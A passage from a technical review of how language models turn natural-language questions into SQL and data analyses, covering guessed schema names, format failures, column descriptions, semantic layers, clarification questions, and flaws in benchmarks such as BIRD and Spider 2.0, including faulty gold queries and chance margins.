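Some of these errors were miscopied names, such as `PM25` for `PM2.5`, and others were references to columns that didn't exist. Such mistakes almost disappeared in the larger models, but a fifth of the 32-billion-parameter model's programs still ran and gave a wrong answer. In one of the benchmark's examples, a program grouped pollution figures by city when the question asked for states. All 13 models are open, so the results show an effect of size but can't show whether openness affects accuracy.

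In an agentic setting, a model can look up the names and values it needs, but it may guess them instead. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three open-weight models carrying out tasks with files and databases. In one database task, Granite 4 Small (32 billion parameters) typically began by querying tables whose names it had guessed, such as `orders`, when the real table was called `enterprise_orders`. The model succeeded in 13 of 30 runs. When the instructions told it to read the schema first, it succeeded in all 30, so it could write the query once it knew the names.

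Unlike a guessed table name, a guessed data value may not produce an error message. In a task with six questions, Granite sometimes filtered on the region code `SW` without checking which codes the data contained, then accepted a result of zero. It also confused an order's ID with its amount and completed only 5 of 30 runs correctly.

DeepSeek V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, succeeded in all 30 runs of the single-question task and checked the stored region codes first in 27 of them. Size doesn't explain this, since DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture but scored 59.4% on the full benchmark, close to Granite's 58.5% and far below V3.1's 92.2%. Roig attributes the improvement from V3 to V3.1 to additional reinforcement learning. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, scored 74.6% and often invented column names.

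DeepSeek V3.1 also mishandled missing information, sometimes using data from a company with a similar name when the one in the question wasn't in the database. In a task with irrelevant tables, it succeeded in 20 of 30 runs, compared with 19 for Granite.

### Breaking the required format

In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) tested whether an intermediate representation helps small and large models equally. The queries searched program code rather than databases. They used CPGQL, the query language of Joern, a tool that turns a program into a searchable graph. The 20 tasks concerned two Java projects and included listing a class's public methods and tracing how a user's input reaches another part of the program.

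Four open-weight models did every task by writing CPGQL directly, by filling in a JSON specification that a program translated into CPGQL, and by calling analysis tools over up to ten steps. Each model did every task three times with each method, for a total of 720 trials. Narasimhan excluded the 60 trials of Llama 3.3 70B with tools because technical faults had spoiled most of them, which left 660. The first three columns show how often the result was right.

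| Model | Direct query | JSON specification | Tools | JSON specifications that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | – | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 53.3% |

The specification improved the large models' scores by 15 and 25 points, but the small models' scores by only 3 and 5. In 35% to 47% of trials, a small model failed to produce valid JSON that followed the format, even though the system returned error messages and allowed three attempts.

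Among the small models' working specifications, 54% of Qwen's and 66% of Llama's gave the right result, about the same as for the large models. This suggests that the small models had more trouble with the format than with the task itself, though they may have kept to the format mainly on easier tasks. Software can force a model to produce valid JSON as it writes. Narasimhan proposes this but did not test it.

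For Qwen 2.5 72B, nearly all of the gain came from tasks that trace data through a program, where accuracy rose from 33.3% to 71.4%. The format has separate properties for the start and end of such a path, so the model only had to fill them in. Working with tools gave the worst results. It used about eight times as many tokens on average as the specification and solved only tasks that the specification also solved. The small models usually stopped after about three steps, often before they had gathered enough information.

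Each of the 20 tasks is worth five points, so the small models' gains amount to one task or less. CPGQL is also rare in training data. Models are much better at SQL, so a specification might offer less improvement over writing SQL directly.

Format failures also appear elsewhere. Granite 4 Small once left out a closing brace when calling a tool and failed to correct it in 19 further attempts. Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest model in the survey-data study, completed no tasks because it couldn't keep to the format the agent software required. Nixon and colleagues found no sign that it was bad at coding.

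Small models have less trouble with plain SQL. When Beskorovainyi returned failed queries to the Qwen and Llama models with the error message, the repairs raised accuracy by only 1.2 to 3.7 points. Large models can also fail to produce an answer in the required form. In a test by Fu and colleagues, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored below an 8-billion-parameter version because it often reached the length limit before writing a final query.

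### Silent errors in survey data

The survey-data study shows what can happen when a small model's program runs normally. Nixon and colleagues asked the models to write code in R, a language for statistics, to turn raw survey files into 102 variables such as sex, income and education. They then compared the results with a version prepared by experienced researchers.

Gemma 4 31B produced 85.9% of the variables correctly, and Ministral 3 14B produced 52.6%. Larger models generally did better, but the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 got 62.1% right, more than the larger Ministral. Ministral created 95.4% of the variables, so most of its mistakes were variables with the wrong contents, which are harder to notice than missing ones.

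When it prepared the income data, for example, Ministral recorded some missing values as 1 instead of −1. Its code ran without a warning and the column looked normal. In the correct data, incomes at 32 were £38.64 lower for people who had been in paid work at 19 than for other participants. In Ministral's data, they were £10.60 higher. The data from Gemma 4 31B gave the correct figure. The study included no frontier models, so it can't show whether small open models make more of these errors than the best closed ones.

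Most models, including small ones, handled sex, ethnicity and body mass index well, because these are defined in nearly the same way everywhere. None of them fully completed housing tenure in any run. Its categories are specific to the survey, and the models had to learn them from the descriptions in the prompt.

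## Supplying the missing vocabulary

Some of the knowledge a model needs, such as the meaning of `flg3` in the payroll database, has to come from outside its training. Synonym lists and natural views give a column better names, while GRED's database description and a reviewer's repair notes corrected errors the model had already made. The remedies below supply knowledge that doesn't fit in a name, such as how a company calculates a figure or which of two meanings the user intended.

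### Describing the columns

The simplest remedy is a short description of each column, which the system adds to the prompt:

```
PAY.sal_amt   annual salary before tax
PAY.eff_dt    date the salary takes effect; may be in the future
EMP.flg3      1 = raise awaiting approval
```

With these lines, a model can easily link "making" to `sal_amt` and can use `flg3` at all. The second line mentions raises entered in advance, but the model still has to write the right condition to handle them whenever someone asks about pay. The descriptions don't connect "sales" to a stored code such as `'SLS'`. If the database also has the ORDERS table, "making" can still mean either salary or revenue, even with good descriptions of both columns.

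Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, measured how much descriptions help current agents. They interviewed six companies and built the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions about 17 datasets, each split across at least two databases. Three agents tried every question five times with no help, with descriptions of the databases and their columns, and with descriptions and hints. The hints defined some specialist terms and explained how the researchers had made the data messy.

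| Agent | No help | Descriptions | Descriptions and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 50% | 48% |

With full help, the best agent answered 57% of questions correctly, one point less than it did without the hints. Descriptions added one to seven points. The gain is small partly because agents without descriptions looked up the tables and columns themselves, making about three to nine more tool calls per attempt than agents with full help. A system that writes its query in one pass can't do this and would probably benefit more from descriptions.

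The hints applied to a whole dataset, so they could mislead an agent on questions that didn't need them. In one case, an agent had the right answer but read a hint about corrupted identifiers, assumed its answer was wrong and replaced it with an incorrect one.

### Renamed columns and dirty data

Few of the failures in this benchmark came from names. In some datasets, Ma and colleagues gave the column that links two tables different names in the two tables, such as `book_id` and `purchase_id`. In others, they corrupted the values, for example by replacing the digit 0 with the letter O, or by writing one amount as "1.5M" and another in words. The table averages the three agents' scores for five datasets.

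| Dataset | Problem in linking records | Questions | No help | Descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | column has two names | 3 | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Yelp | column has two names | 7 | 71% | 74% | 63% |
| Films | corrupted values | 10 | 46% | 53% | 59% |
| Federal contracts | corrupted values | 10 | 21% | 40% | 41% |
| Music sales | same song written in different ways | 3 | 18% | 18% | 51% |

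The agents performed much better with renamed columns than with corrupted values. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ in difficulty and most of these datasets have other problems. For instance, the book identifiers also had different prefixes in the two tables. Hints helped most with the songs, where an agent has to identify several entries as the same recording.

An LLM judge sorted 196 wrong answers by cause. It attributed 57% to faulty code or calculations, 31% to a wrong plan and only 11% to the wrong tables or columns. A person who checked 30 of these judgements fully agreed with 20, so the shares are approximate.

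### Hints written for one question

BIRD supplies a hint called "evidence" with most questions. Yun and Lee (2025), in *SEED*, describe four kinds:

- a calculation, such as the formula for a rate
- specialist knowledge, such as the blood-test result that counts as above normal
- a synonym, such as "female refers to gender = 'F'"
- the meaning of a stored value, such as the Czech phrase `POPLATEK TYDNE` for weekly issuance

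For the question "who's making the most in sales right now?", a hint in this style might read "making refers to sal_amt; in sales refers to dept_nm = 'Sales'; right now refers to the latest eff_dt up to today." The hint resolves all three difficult expressions, so the model only has to assemble the query. It doesn't help with the next question, about who joined the marketing department this year.

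Yun and Lee tested existing systems on BIRD without hints, with the original hints and with hints that their own system, SEED, generated. SEED reads the schema, the description files and some stored values, and runs sample queries to check what a word might refer to. These are execution accuracy scores, with GPT-4o generating the automatic hints:

| System | No hints | BIRD's hints | Automatic hints |
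|---|---|---|---|
| RSL-SQL (GPT-4o) | 54.5% | 65.8% | 58.3% |
| CHESS, with schema selection (GPT-4o mini) | 49.6% | 60.4% | 54.8% |
| CodeS 15B | 44.4% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| CodeS 7B | 41.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| DAIL-SQL (GPT-4) | 35.5% | 56.3% | 51.6% |

BIRD's hints added between 11 and 21 points. Automatic hints gave RSL-SQL about a third of the gain it got from BIRD's hints, but they helped the two CodeS models more than BIRD's hints did.

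The human experts' 92.96% on BIRD depended on the hints too. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) reports that the experts scored 72.37% without them. The usual comparison between leading systems and human experts therefore depends on hints that neither would normally have.

Some of the hints are wrong. In BIRD's development set of 1,534 questions, Yun and Lee found 148 with no hint and 105 with a faulty one. One hint wrote a status value as `'restricted'`, but the database stored it as `'Restricted'`. Correcting the 105 faulty hints raised CodeS 15B's accuracy on those questions from 44.8% to 54.3%.

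### Why these hints inflate scores

Whoever writes such a hint has to understand both the question and the database, which is much of the system's work. The manager in the payroll example could not have written one. Many hints also contain part of the gold query. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the rate of free school meals. The hint defines the rate as one column divided by another, and the gold query contains exactly that division.

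Training on such hints makes a model depend on them. CodeS 7B, trained with hints, scored 57.2% with them and 41.7% when Nan and colleagues tested it without the leaked answers. A version trained without hints scored 45.0% in the same test. This dependence may also explain why automatic hints helped the CodeS models so much in SEED's experiment, since the hints restored a kind of input that the models had been trained on.

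Published scores rarely show this dependence. Nan and colleagues found that only five of the 52 methods on BIRD's leaderboard reported a result without hints, and the best of these ranked 33rd.

### Defining terms once in a semantic layer

A semantic layer stores a definition once, for use in every question. An invented entry for the payroll database might be:

```
measure:  current_salary
words:    pay, salary, earnings, making
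column:   PAY.sal_amt
row:      latest eff_dt up to today, for each employee
```

The model specifies `current_salary` for the Sales department, highest first, and a compiler writes the SQL. The compiler adds the date rule every time, so the model can't omit it. But if the layer also defines `revenue`, the model can still wrongly match "making" to that measure, and the compiler will produce a valid query for revenue. If someone asks for the average raise and nobody has defined a raise, the system can't answer the question through the layer, even though the data are in PAY.

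Ganz and Perigaud (2026), who work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, measured this trade-off in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. They ran 11 questions about an invented insurance company 20 times each, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Each model either wrote SQL directly or used dbt's layer. On the original tables, the layer could express eight questions, and the other three required longer chains of joins than it allowed.

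| Questions | Claude, direct SQL | GPT, direct SQL | Claude, layer | GPT, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 within the layer's reach | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 outside it | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| All 11, after adding three simpler tables | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

The last row is the one dbt emphasises. The new tables, which combined existing ones, raised the accuracy of direct SQL by 20 to 25 points, more than the layer's remaining lead of 8 to 16 points. An LLM had designed the tables to cover these 11 questions, so the result doesn't show how often a new question would fall outside the layer.

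When direct SQL fails, it tends to return a plausible wrong number, while the layer returns an error message for questions it doesn't cover. For the payroll manager, an error message is better than the name of the wrong employee, but the layer is only worth using if it covers enough questions.

### Tests by people who don't sell one

*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) uses the same insurance data and names no employer or product. One table links people to policies, and a code records whether a person holds the policy or sold it. In Ai's system, the model chooses a defined relationship such as "policy holder", and the compiler adds the matching code to the query. The main comparison ran 38 questions three times each. Ai's system answered 37 of them correctly in every run, compared with 21 for direct SQL. It refused once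 and never returned a wrong answer, while direct SQL returned at least 29 wrong answers.

This test is independent of vendors but not of the benchmark, because Ai developed the compiler while inspecting the questions. The system also had business definitions that the direct method lacked. Ai acknowledges that the result can't show whether the definitions or the compiler made the difference.

Khoeurn and colleagues did separate the two, and their agents did better with a plain lookup of business terms than with a tool that compiled SQL. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on one set of databases, agents with the lookup scored 24.9 points higher than agents with neither, and 18.3 points higher than agents with the compiler. However, the compiler could only join directly linked tables, and a more capable one might have helped.

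Definitions can also help when supplied as plain text. Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave three frontier models a four-kilobyte document that explained a retail database's measures and conventions. The document raised each model's accuracy on 100 questions to about 68%, up from between 45.5% and 50.5%. Their employer, Cube, sells a semantic layer too. They cite a study on internal data at the drug company Bayer, in which a similar document raised GPT-4's accuracy on 60 drug-safety queries from 8.3% to 78.3%.

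A document doesn't guarantee correct answers, as the low scores in the company-rules test by Liao and colleagues show.

### What a maintained layer costs

Somebody has to write the semantic layer's definitions and update them when the business changes. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) lists columns and joins missing from the layer among its system's recurring failures, and its remedy for both is to improve the layer rather than the agent.

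Checking queries against the definitions also uses more computing. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system that rejects any query that omits a required filter or exceeds the user's access rights, then asks the model to try again. It used about five times as many tokens as direct SQL and took 1.3 times as long. The checks worked for all four models tested, including an open-weight one, but even the strongest model sometimes failed to refuse a request for an undefined measure or to ask what an unclear one meant.

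Limiting coverage to keep terms reliable has a weakness. A compiler can reject a measure that doesn't exist, but a model may first replace it with one that does. If the payroll layer has no `average_raise`, a model might use the average of `current_salary` instead, and the compiler would accept it.

### Looking at the stored values

Some of the missing vocabulary is in the data. If `dept_nm` contains `'SLS'`, a system that lists the distinct department names will find that value and can infer that it means Sales. No one has to write anything in advance, and the list stays current when the company adds a department.

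Nan and colleagues' DIVER system searches in this way. It splits a question into parts and, for each part, uses tools that list a column's values, look for similar values or read a column's description. It then passes its findings as a hint to another text-to-SQL system. For a question about a "state special school", it can list a column's values, find the abbreviation `SSS` and connect it to the phrase. A search for text similar to the question would probably miss that match.

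On BIRD without the original hints, DIVER raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.1% to 43.0% and DIN-SQL's from 38.1% to 44.7%. The fine-tuned CodeS 15B gained only three points. On Spider-DK, where questions require unstated knowledge, DIVER raised DIN-SQL's accuracy from 55.9% to 69.3%. On ordinary Spider questions, which seldom need such help, DIN-SQL's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.4%, so extra findings can evidently lower accuracy when a model already has enough information.

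Nan and colleagues divided BIRD's hints into two groups and found that hints about formulas and SQL functions helped only if the system also had the right columns and values. A correct date condition doesn't help the payroll query if the query also filters on a department name that isn't in the table.

Stored values don't always make clear how to use a column. Nobody can tell what `flg3` means from its zeros and ones alone. Future dates in `eff_dt` show that the payroll office enters some raises early, but a model still has to detect the dates and infer that it should exclude those raises. Stored values may also help much less when they are codes, as in the SAP tables that Bodensohn and colleagues studied.

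### Asking the user

Only the manager knows whether "making" refers to salary or revenue. No description or layer can resolve that ambiguity, but the system can by asking, "Do you mean the highest salary or the most sales revenue?" The manager can't say, however, whether `eff_dt` includes future raises or whether the database uses `'Sales'` or `'SLS'`. Asking about those wastes the manager's time and may produce a guess.

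Testing this requires someone to answer the model's questions. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated user for this in ConDABench, a set of 1,420 problems based on published data analyses. Each problem comes with code that reproduces the published answer, and the simulated user consults that code when the model asks something. One problem concerns the ratings of "low-budget" horror films but doesn't define the term. The simulated user explains that low-budget means under $1,000,000 only if the model asks.

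A real user may never have chosen a threshold, so these conversations are easier than many real ones. Even so, longer conversations did not reliably produce better answers. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with relatively few exchanges, GPT-4.1 needed many more to reach a similar level, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower despite long conversations. Dutta and colleagues found that some models that often asked for clarification, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also produced more unnecessary replies and steps and tended to lose track of details. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones generally solved more problems in fewer exchanges.

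The answer to one question can also raise another. If the payroll manager means revenue, the system needs to know the period, which doesn't come up in the same form for salary. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIDE-Bench, which tests such sequences using 514 queries from BIRD. The table compares the model least prone to asking needless questions with one that asked questions often.

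| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked something when the question had layered ambiguity | 9.7% | 60.1% |
| Asked something when it did not | 0.4% | 20.0% |
| Identified the first ambiguity | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| Identified both | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrote the correct query | 35.9% | 32.4% |

Claude rarely asked for clarification and usually guessed. Qwen found the first ambiguity much more often, but it also interrupted one in five users whose questions lacked that ambiguity, and its final queries were no more accurate. All 12 models identified both ambiguities in fewer than 5% of cases. Even when Liu and colleagues resolved the first ambiguity in advance, the models found the second in only 1.2% to 13.8% of cases, so encouraging them to ask more often would probably add interruptions without finding many more ambiguities.

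Users also change their minds after seeing a result. In other TIDE-Bench conversations, the user withdrew or replaced part of the request, as the payroll manager might by saying "not just sales, everyone". The models changed their queries in at least 94.9% of these cases, but only about half of the revised queries were correct. Removing a condition was usually the hardest change. It gives the simplest SQL, but the model has to work out which earlier condition the user no longer wants.

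An early misunderstanding can remain after such a correction. One user asked which coaches had "disappointing seasons" between 2000 and 2010. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B both took this to mean a losing record, as the user intended, but without asking, they used the coach's own record instead of the team's. When the user extended the question to all years, both models correctly removed the dates but still used the coach's record.

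## What benchmark scores show and hide

A measured loss of accuracy depends on the benchmark as well as the system. A system can look more or less robust than it is because of who wrote the questions, how many there are, how accurate the gold queries are, or how researchers combine the results.

### Whether the question or the query came first

Some benchmark creators start with SQL and have people turn it into questions. For WikiSQL, an early set of simple questions about Wikipedia tables, they generated the queries automatically and paid crowdworkers to phrase them naturally. Annotators also started from existing SQL for Spider 2.0 and for BEAVER, which draws on organisations' private data warehouses. A writer who can see the query tends to reuse its words. *LLMSQL*, a cleaned version of WikiSQL, includes the question "The episode with production code 9ABX02 was originally aired on what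 date?", and the matching query uses the columns `Production code` and `Original air date`.

For BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a small benchmark built on databases from the data-sharing site Kaggle, annotators wrote the questions first and the SQL afterward. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (Jin, Choi and colleagues) discusses a BIRD question about which "state special schools" have the most "enrollees from grades 1 through 12". The gold query filters on `DOC = 31` and sorts by `Enrollment (K-12)`. No column name corresponds to "state special schools", and "enrollees from grades 1 through 12" only resembles `Enrollment (K-12)`. *SQLSpace* (Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2025) also reports that exact column names appear less often in BIRD's questions than in Spider's, whose annotators wrote question and query together.

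Whether annotators write the question first affects how large a robustness gap can be. When questions echo the column names, a system starts with a high score and can lose much of it once someone replaces those words. When the original questions already differ from the schema, the same system starts with a lower score and can lose less. A small gap on BIRD is therefore weak evidence that a system handles unfamiliar words, especially because BIRD's hints contain many of the schema's terms. Annotators who write the question first also know what the database contains, unlike the German students in the study by Dörschner and colleagues.

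### Equal averages, different consistency

Suppose three invented systems each answer ten questions in an original and a reworded version:

| System | Original right | Reworded right | Average accuracy | Robustness gap | Relative drop | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 70% | 20 points | 25% | 60% |
| B | 8 | 6 | 70% | 20 points | 25% | 40% |
| C | 4 | 3 | 35% | 10 points | 25% | 30% |

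The relative drop is the gap divided by the original accuracy. By that measure, C is as robust as A, and its gap is half as large because its original accuracy was lower.

A and B have the same average, gap and relative drop. Both answered questions 1 to 8 correctly in the original wording. After rewording, A answered 1 to 6 correctly, while B answered 1 to 4, 9 and 10. Rewording changed the outcome for two of A's questions and six of B's, so a user of B has less reason to expect that a question that worked once will work again in slightly different words.

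The last column measures consistency as the share of questions answered correctly in every wording. This share can only stay the same or fall as researchers add wordings, so two studies' results are comparable only if they used the same number of wordings. With ten wordings and 90% accuracy on each, the share would be 90% if the system always failed on the same questions and about 35% if the failures were independent. It could be as low as zero.

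### Changes that should leave the query alone

Researchers can measure consistency without any gold queries. *MT-Teql* (Ma and Wang, 2022) does this with a method borrowed from software testing. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can check a sine program without a table of correct values by running it on both inputs and reporting a fault if the results differ. Similarly, adding "tell me" before "what is the age of all singers?" should not change the SQL, and neither should listing the columns in a different order or deleting a column that the query doesn't need.

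Ma and Wang defined 12 such changes, four to the question and eight to the schema, and used them to make 62,430 variants of Spider's development questions. They tested nine systems, all older than today's LLMs. A variant counted as a failure if the system's query differed in structure from the one it wrote for the original input. These are four of the systems:

| System | Accuracy on Spider | Failures, all changes | Failures, synonyms |
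|---|---|---|---|
| DuoRAT with a large BERT model | 63.2% | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| RAT-SQL | 53.5% | 1.9% | 21.8% |
| IRNet | 52.8% | 4.0% | 37.8% |
| SyntaxSQLNet | 22.4% | 3.2% | 13.3% |

DuoRAT was the most accurate of the nine but failed twice as often as RAT-SQL overall. But the overall figure mostly reflects changes to the schema, since only 639 variants replaced a word with a synonym, such as "amount" for "number". RAT-SQL failed more often than DuoRAT on those variants, so which of the two is more robust depends on the mix of changes in the test.

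SyntaxSQLNet was slightly more consistent overall than DuoRAT, although it answered fewer than a quarter of Spider's questions correctly. A system counts as consistent even if it repeats a wrong query, so the test can only supplement a measure of accuracy. However, a company can apply the test to its own schema and users' questions without writing SQL. Someone still has to check that each change preserves the meaning. Ma and Wang note that "the amount of" can mean either a count or a sum, depending on the column.

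### Groups of questions that every model finds hard

An average can also hide which questions a system gets wrong. Srikanth and colleagues imagine three models that each score 80%. One fails on every question of a certain kind, another fails equally often on all kinds, and the third has mixed results within each kind. The first model would be useless to a company whose users mostly ask the kind of question it fails on.

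To find such groups, the researchers had an LLM describe each question and its gold query with 187 yes-or-no features, such as whether the question uses exact column names. They then sorted the 2,568 development questions of Spider and BIRD into 14 groups of questions with similar features and compared 13 models. The table shows execution accuracy for two of the models on four of the groups.

| Group | Questions | Of these, from BIRD | GPT-4o | CodeGemma 7B |
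|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 52 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 303 | 254 | 63.0% | 48.2% |
| 8 | 230 | 223 | 27.4% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 160 | 133 | 33.1% | 21.9% |

All 13 models, none of them recent, did badly on groups 8 and 10. Questions in group 8 combine complicated conditions with technical jargon. The benchmark alone doesn't explain the poor results on group 8, because most questions in both group 8 and group 2 come from BIRD, and GPT-4o did much better on group 2. A model with 7 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o on group 1, whose questions mostly filter a single column.

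The method can also place new questions in the existing groups. The largest share of Spider-Realistic questions, 16.5%, fell into a group where GPT-4o scored 56.2%, and only 2.6% fell into the group where it scored highest. A company could sort its own questions this way before relying on a published average. But the groups are approximate, because the LLM's judgements about features agreed with human judgements only 73% of the time.

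### How much of a difference is chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that people might ask, so its scores vary by chance. If a system would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its score on n questions chosen at random falls within about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p in 95% of samples. At 50% accuracy, this gives:

| Questions | Margin (points) | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
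| 100 | ±9.8 | the BIRD sample that Jin and colleagues corrected |
| 135 | ±8.4 | the SQLite questions in Spider 2.0-Lite |
| 200 | ±6.9 | the Spider questions in *SQLStructEval* |
| 547 | ±4.2 | all of Spider 2.0-Snow |
| 1,534 | ±2.5 | BIRD's development set |

Beskorovainyi compared open models on BIRD's full development set, which can separate models a few points apart, while a test on 135 questions usually can't. The formula also treats the questions as independent, but Spider's 1,034 development questions use only 20 databases, and a system that misreads one schema may fail on many questions about it. The uncertainty about a system's accuracy on a new database is therefore larger than the table shows.

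Comparing the same questions before and after a change reduces the uncertainty. Suppose a system answers 100 of 200 original questions correctly and 90 of the altered ones, a gap of 5 points. If the two sets contained unrelated questions, the margin on the gap would be ±9.8 points, and the loss could easily be chance. With matched questions, the difficulty of each question affects both scores, and only those whose outcome changed contribute to the gap. If b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the margin is about

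1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With 14 losses and 4 gains, the margin on the 5-point gap is ±4.1 points, so the loss is probably real. With 40 losses and 30 gains, the gap is still 5 points but the margin is ±8.2. Matching helps less when a system is inconsistent. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two averages.

Repeating the same questions can't replace adding new ones. Suppose a system always answers the same 100 of 200 questions correctly. Ten runs produce 2,000 answers, but the margin remains about 7 points because the test still covers only 200 questions, and another 200 could be easier or harder. Putting 2,000 into the first formula would wrongly give a margin of ±2.2 points. Repeated runs measure only how much a model's answers to the same question vary. The developers of Ruby on Rails (2026), a framework for building websites, likewise advise readers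 of their coding-agent test to treat three attempts at each of 21 tasks as 21 observations, not 63.

### What auditors found in the gold queries

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't help if the reference answers are wrong. The audit by Jin and colleagues found errors in more than half of the examples it covered. The same group extended that work in a longer paper, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), which found errors in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public gold queries in a later version of Spider 2.0's questions. An LLM agent ran small queries to check each example, and human experts made the final decisions. The percentages below are shares of the faulty examples, which could have more than one problem.

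| Problem | Example | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't do what the question asks | limits included although the question excludes them | 29% | 49% |
| Query misreads the data or schema | school districts treated as schools | 58% | 58% |
| Wrong specialist knowledge | "K-12" taken to mean grades 1 to 12, without kindergarten | 11% | 12% |
| Ambiguous question | "doctor's diagnosis" fits columns in two tables | 30% | 24% |

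The most common problem was that annotators misunderstood the data or schema, an error that mismatched terminology also causes in models. For example, BIRD's documentation marks the `rtype` column as "unuseful", although it separates schools from districts, and the annotators left it out of queries about schools that needed it. Gold queries are therefore probably least reliable where a column's meaning is unclear, which is where a test of vocabulary depends on them most.

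The headline figures include ambiguous questions and faulty hints, so they overstate how many gold queries are wrong. Jin and Zhu also corrected a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's development set. They changed 48 of them, and in 41 of those they changed the SQL.

Other audits also found many faults. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports wrong gold queries in 52.1% of about 2,500 BIRD training examples, though this is again largely the same team. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, a separate group at Google (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) traced more than two thirds of a system's apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA to flawed reference answers.

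Jin and Zhu then ran 16 systems on their 100 questions before and after correction. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. For 12 questions, correcting only the gold query turned a CHESS failure into a success, and in 11 of those cases CHESS's original query had already been right. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh. Jin and colleagues found that it had sometimes received credit for making the same mistake as the annotators, leaving out the DISTINCT keyword that removes duplicates from a count.

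The rankings before and after correction correlated at only 0.32, too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 systems. A sample of 100 questions can't reliably separate systems a few points apart, so some of the reordering means little, but the 19-point rise for CHESS is too large to dismiss this way.

### How faulty answers hide or imitate a robustness gap

Studies of rewording usually keep the original gold queries, including the faulty ones. Suppose 40 of 100 questions have a gold query that no correct answer can match. On the other 60, rewording lowers the number of right answers from 48 to 36, or from 80% to 60%. If the system is marked wrong on the 40 questions with faulty gold queries in both wordings, its measured accuracy on all 100 falls from 48% to 36%. The measured drop is then 12 points, although the drop on the questions with sound gold queries is 20. The relative drop is 25%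 either way, which is one reason to report it alongside the drop in points.

A faulty gold query can also make an improvement look like a loss. The payroll example has three employees but four rows in PAY, because Ortiz has two salaries on record. Suppose the gold query for "How many employees are on the payroll?" is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(emp_no) FROM PAY;
```

This query returns 4 because it counts rows instead of people. A model that makes the same mistake gets credit. If the question is then reworded as "How many different people are on the payroll?", the model may write `COUNT(DISTINCT emp_no)` and return 3, the correct number. The benchmark would mark this answer wrong and count it as an error caused by the rewording.

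Even when the gold query is correct, a benchmark can accept a wrong query if both return the same result on the test data. A BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and text sorting places "11:00" before "2:00". No lap in the data was long enough for this to matter, so a query that sorted the text returned the right driver. When Jin and Zhu corrected the question, they added an artificial lap of eleven minutes to catch the error. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check by generating test databases with duplicates, missing values and other cases that can separate a wrong query from a right one.

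Empty results cause a similar problem. *LLMSQL* found that 49.25% of WikiSQL's queries returned no rows, mostly because the capitalization of their values didn't match the table. If a system linked a reworded question to the wrong column, its query could also return no rows, and a comparison of results would count it as correct.

### When the data change after the answers

Spider 2.0 uses some databases whose owners continue to update them, while the gold answers stay fixed. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* lists 32 mismatches from the company's own evaluation on Spider 2.0-Snow:

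| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Data changed or unavailable in the test copy | 20 |
| Differences between database engines | 5 |
| Database no longer accessible | 3 |
| Wrong query | 4 |

In one case, a count of users had risen from 465 to 467. The company had a reason to blame the benchmark because it was judging its own system, but it published the cause it assigned to each case. Data changes could also distort a robustness test. If researchers ran the original questions in spring and the reworded ones in autumn, new data could lower the second score even if the model handled both wordings equally well.

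Emergence AI also counted 10 to 12 points of ambiguity in an average question. One question asks how many days passed between each visitor's first visit and first purchase. The answer depends on the time zone, what counts as a visit, and nine other choices. The count includes minor choices such as column headings and sort order, so it is much broader than ABISS's definition of ambiguity. But if results are compared strictly, an answer can be marked wrong because of even a minor choice.

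### The current top scores and what they leave out

The leading published scores come from very different systems, so the table gives only a rough picture of progress.

| Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
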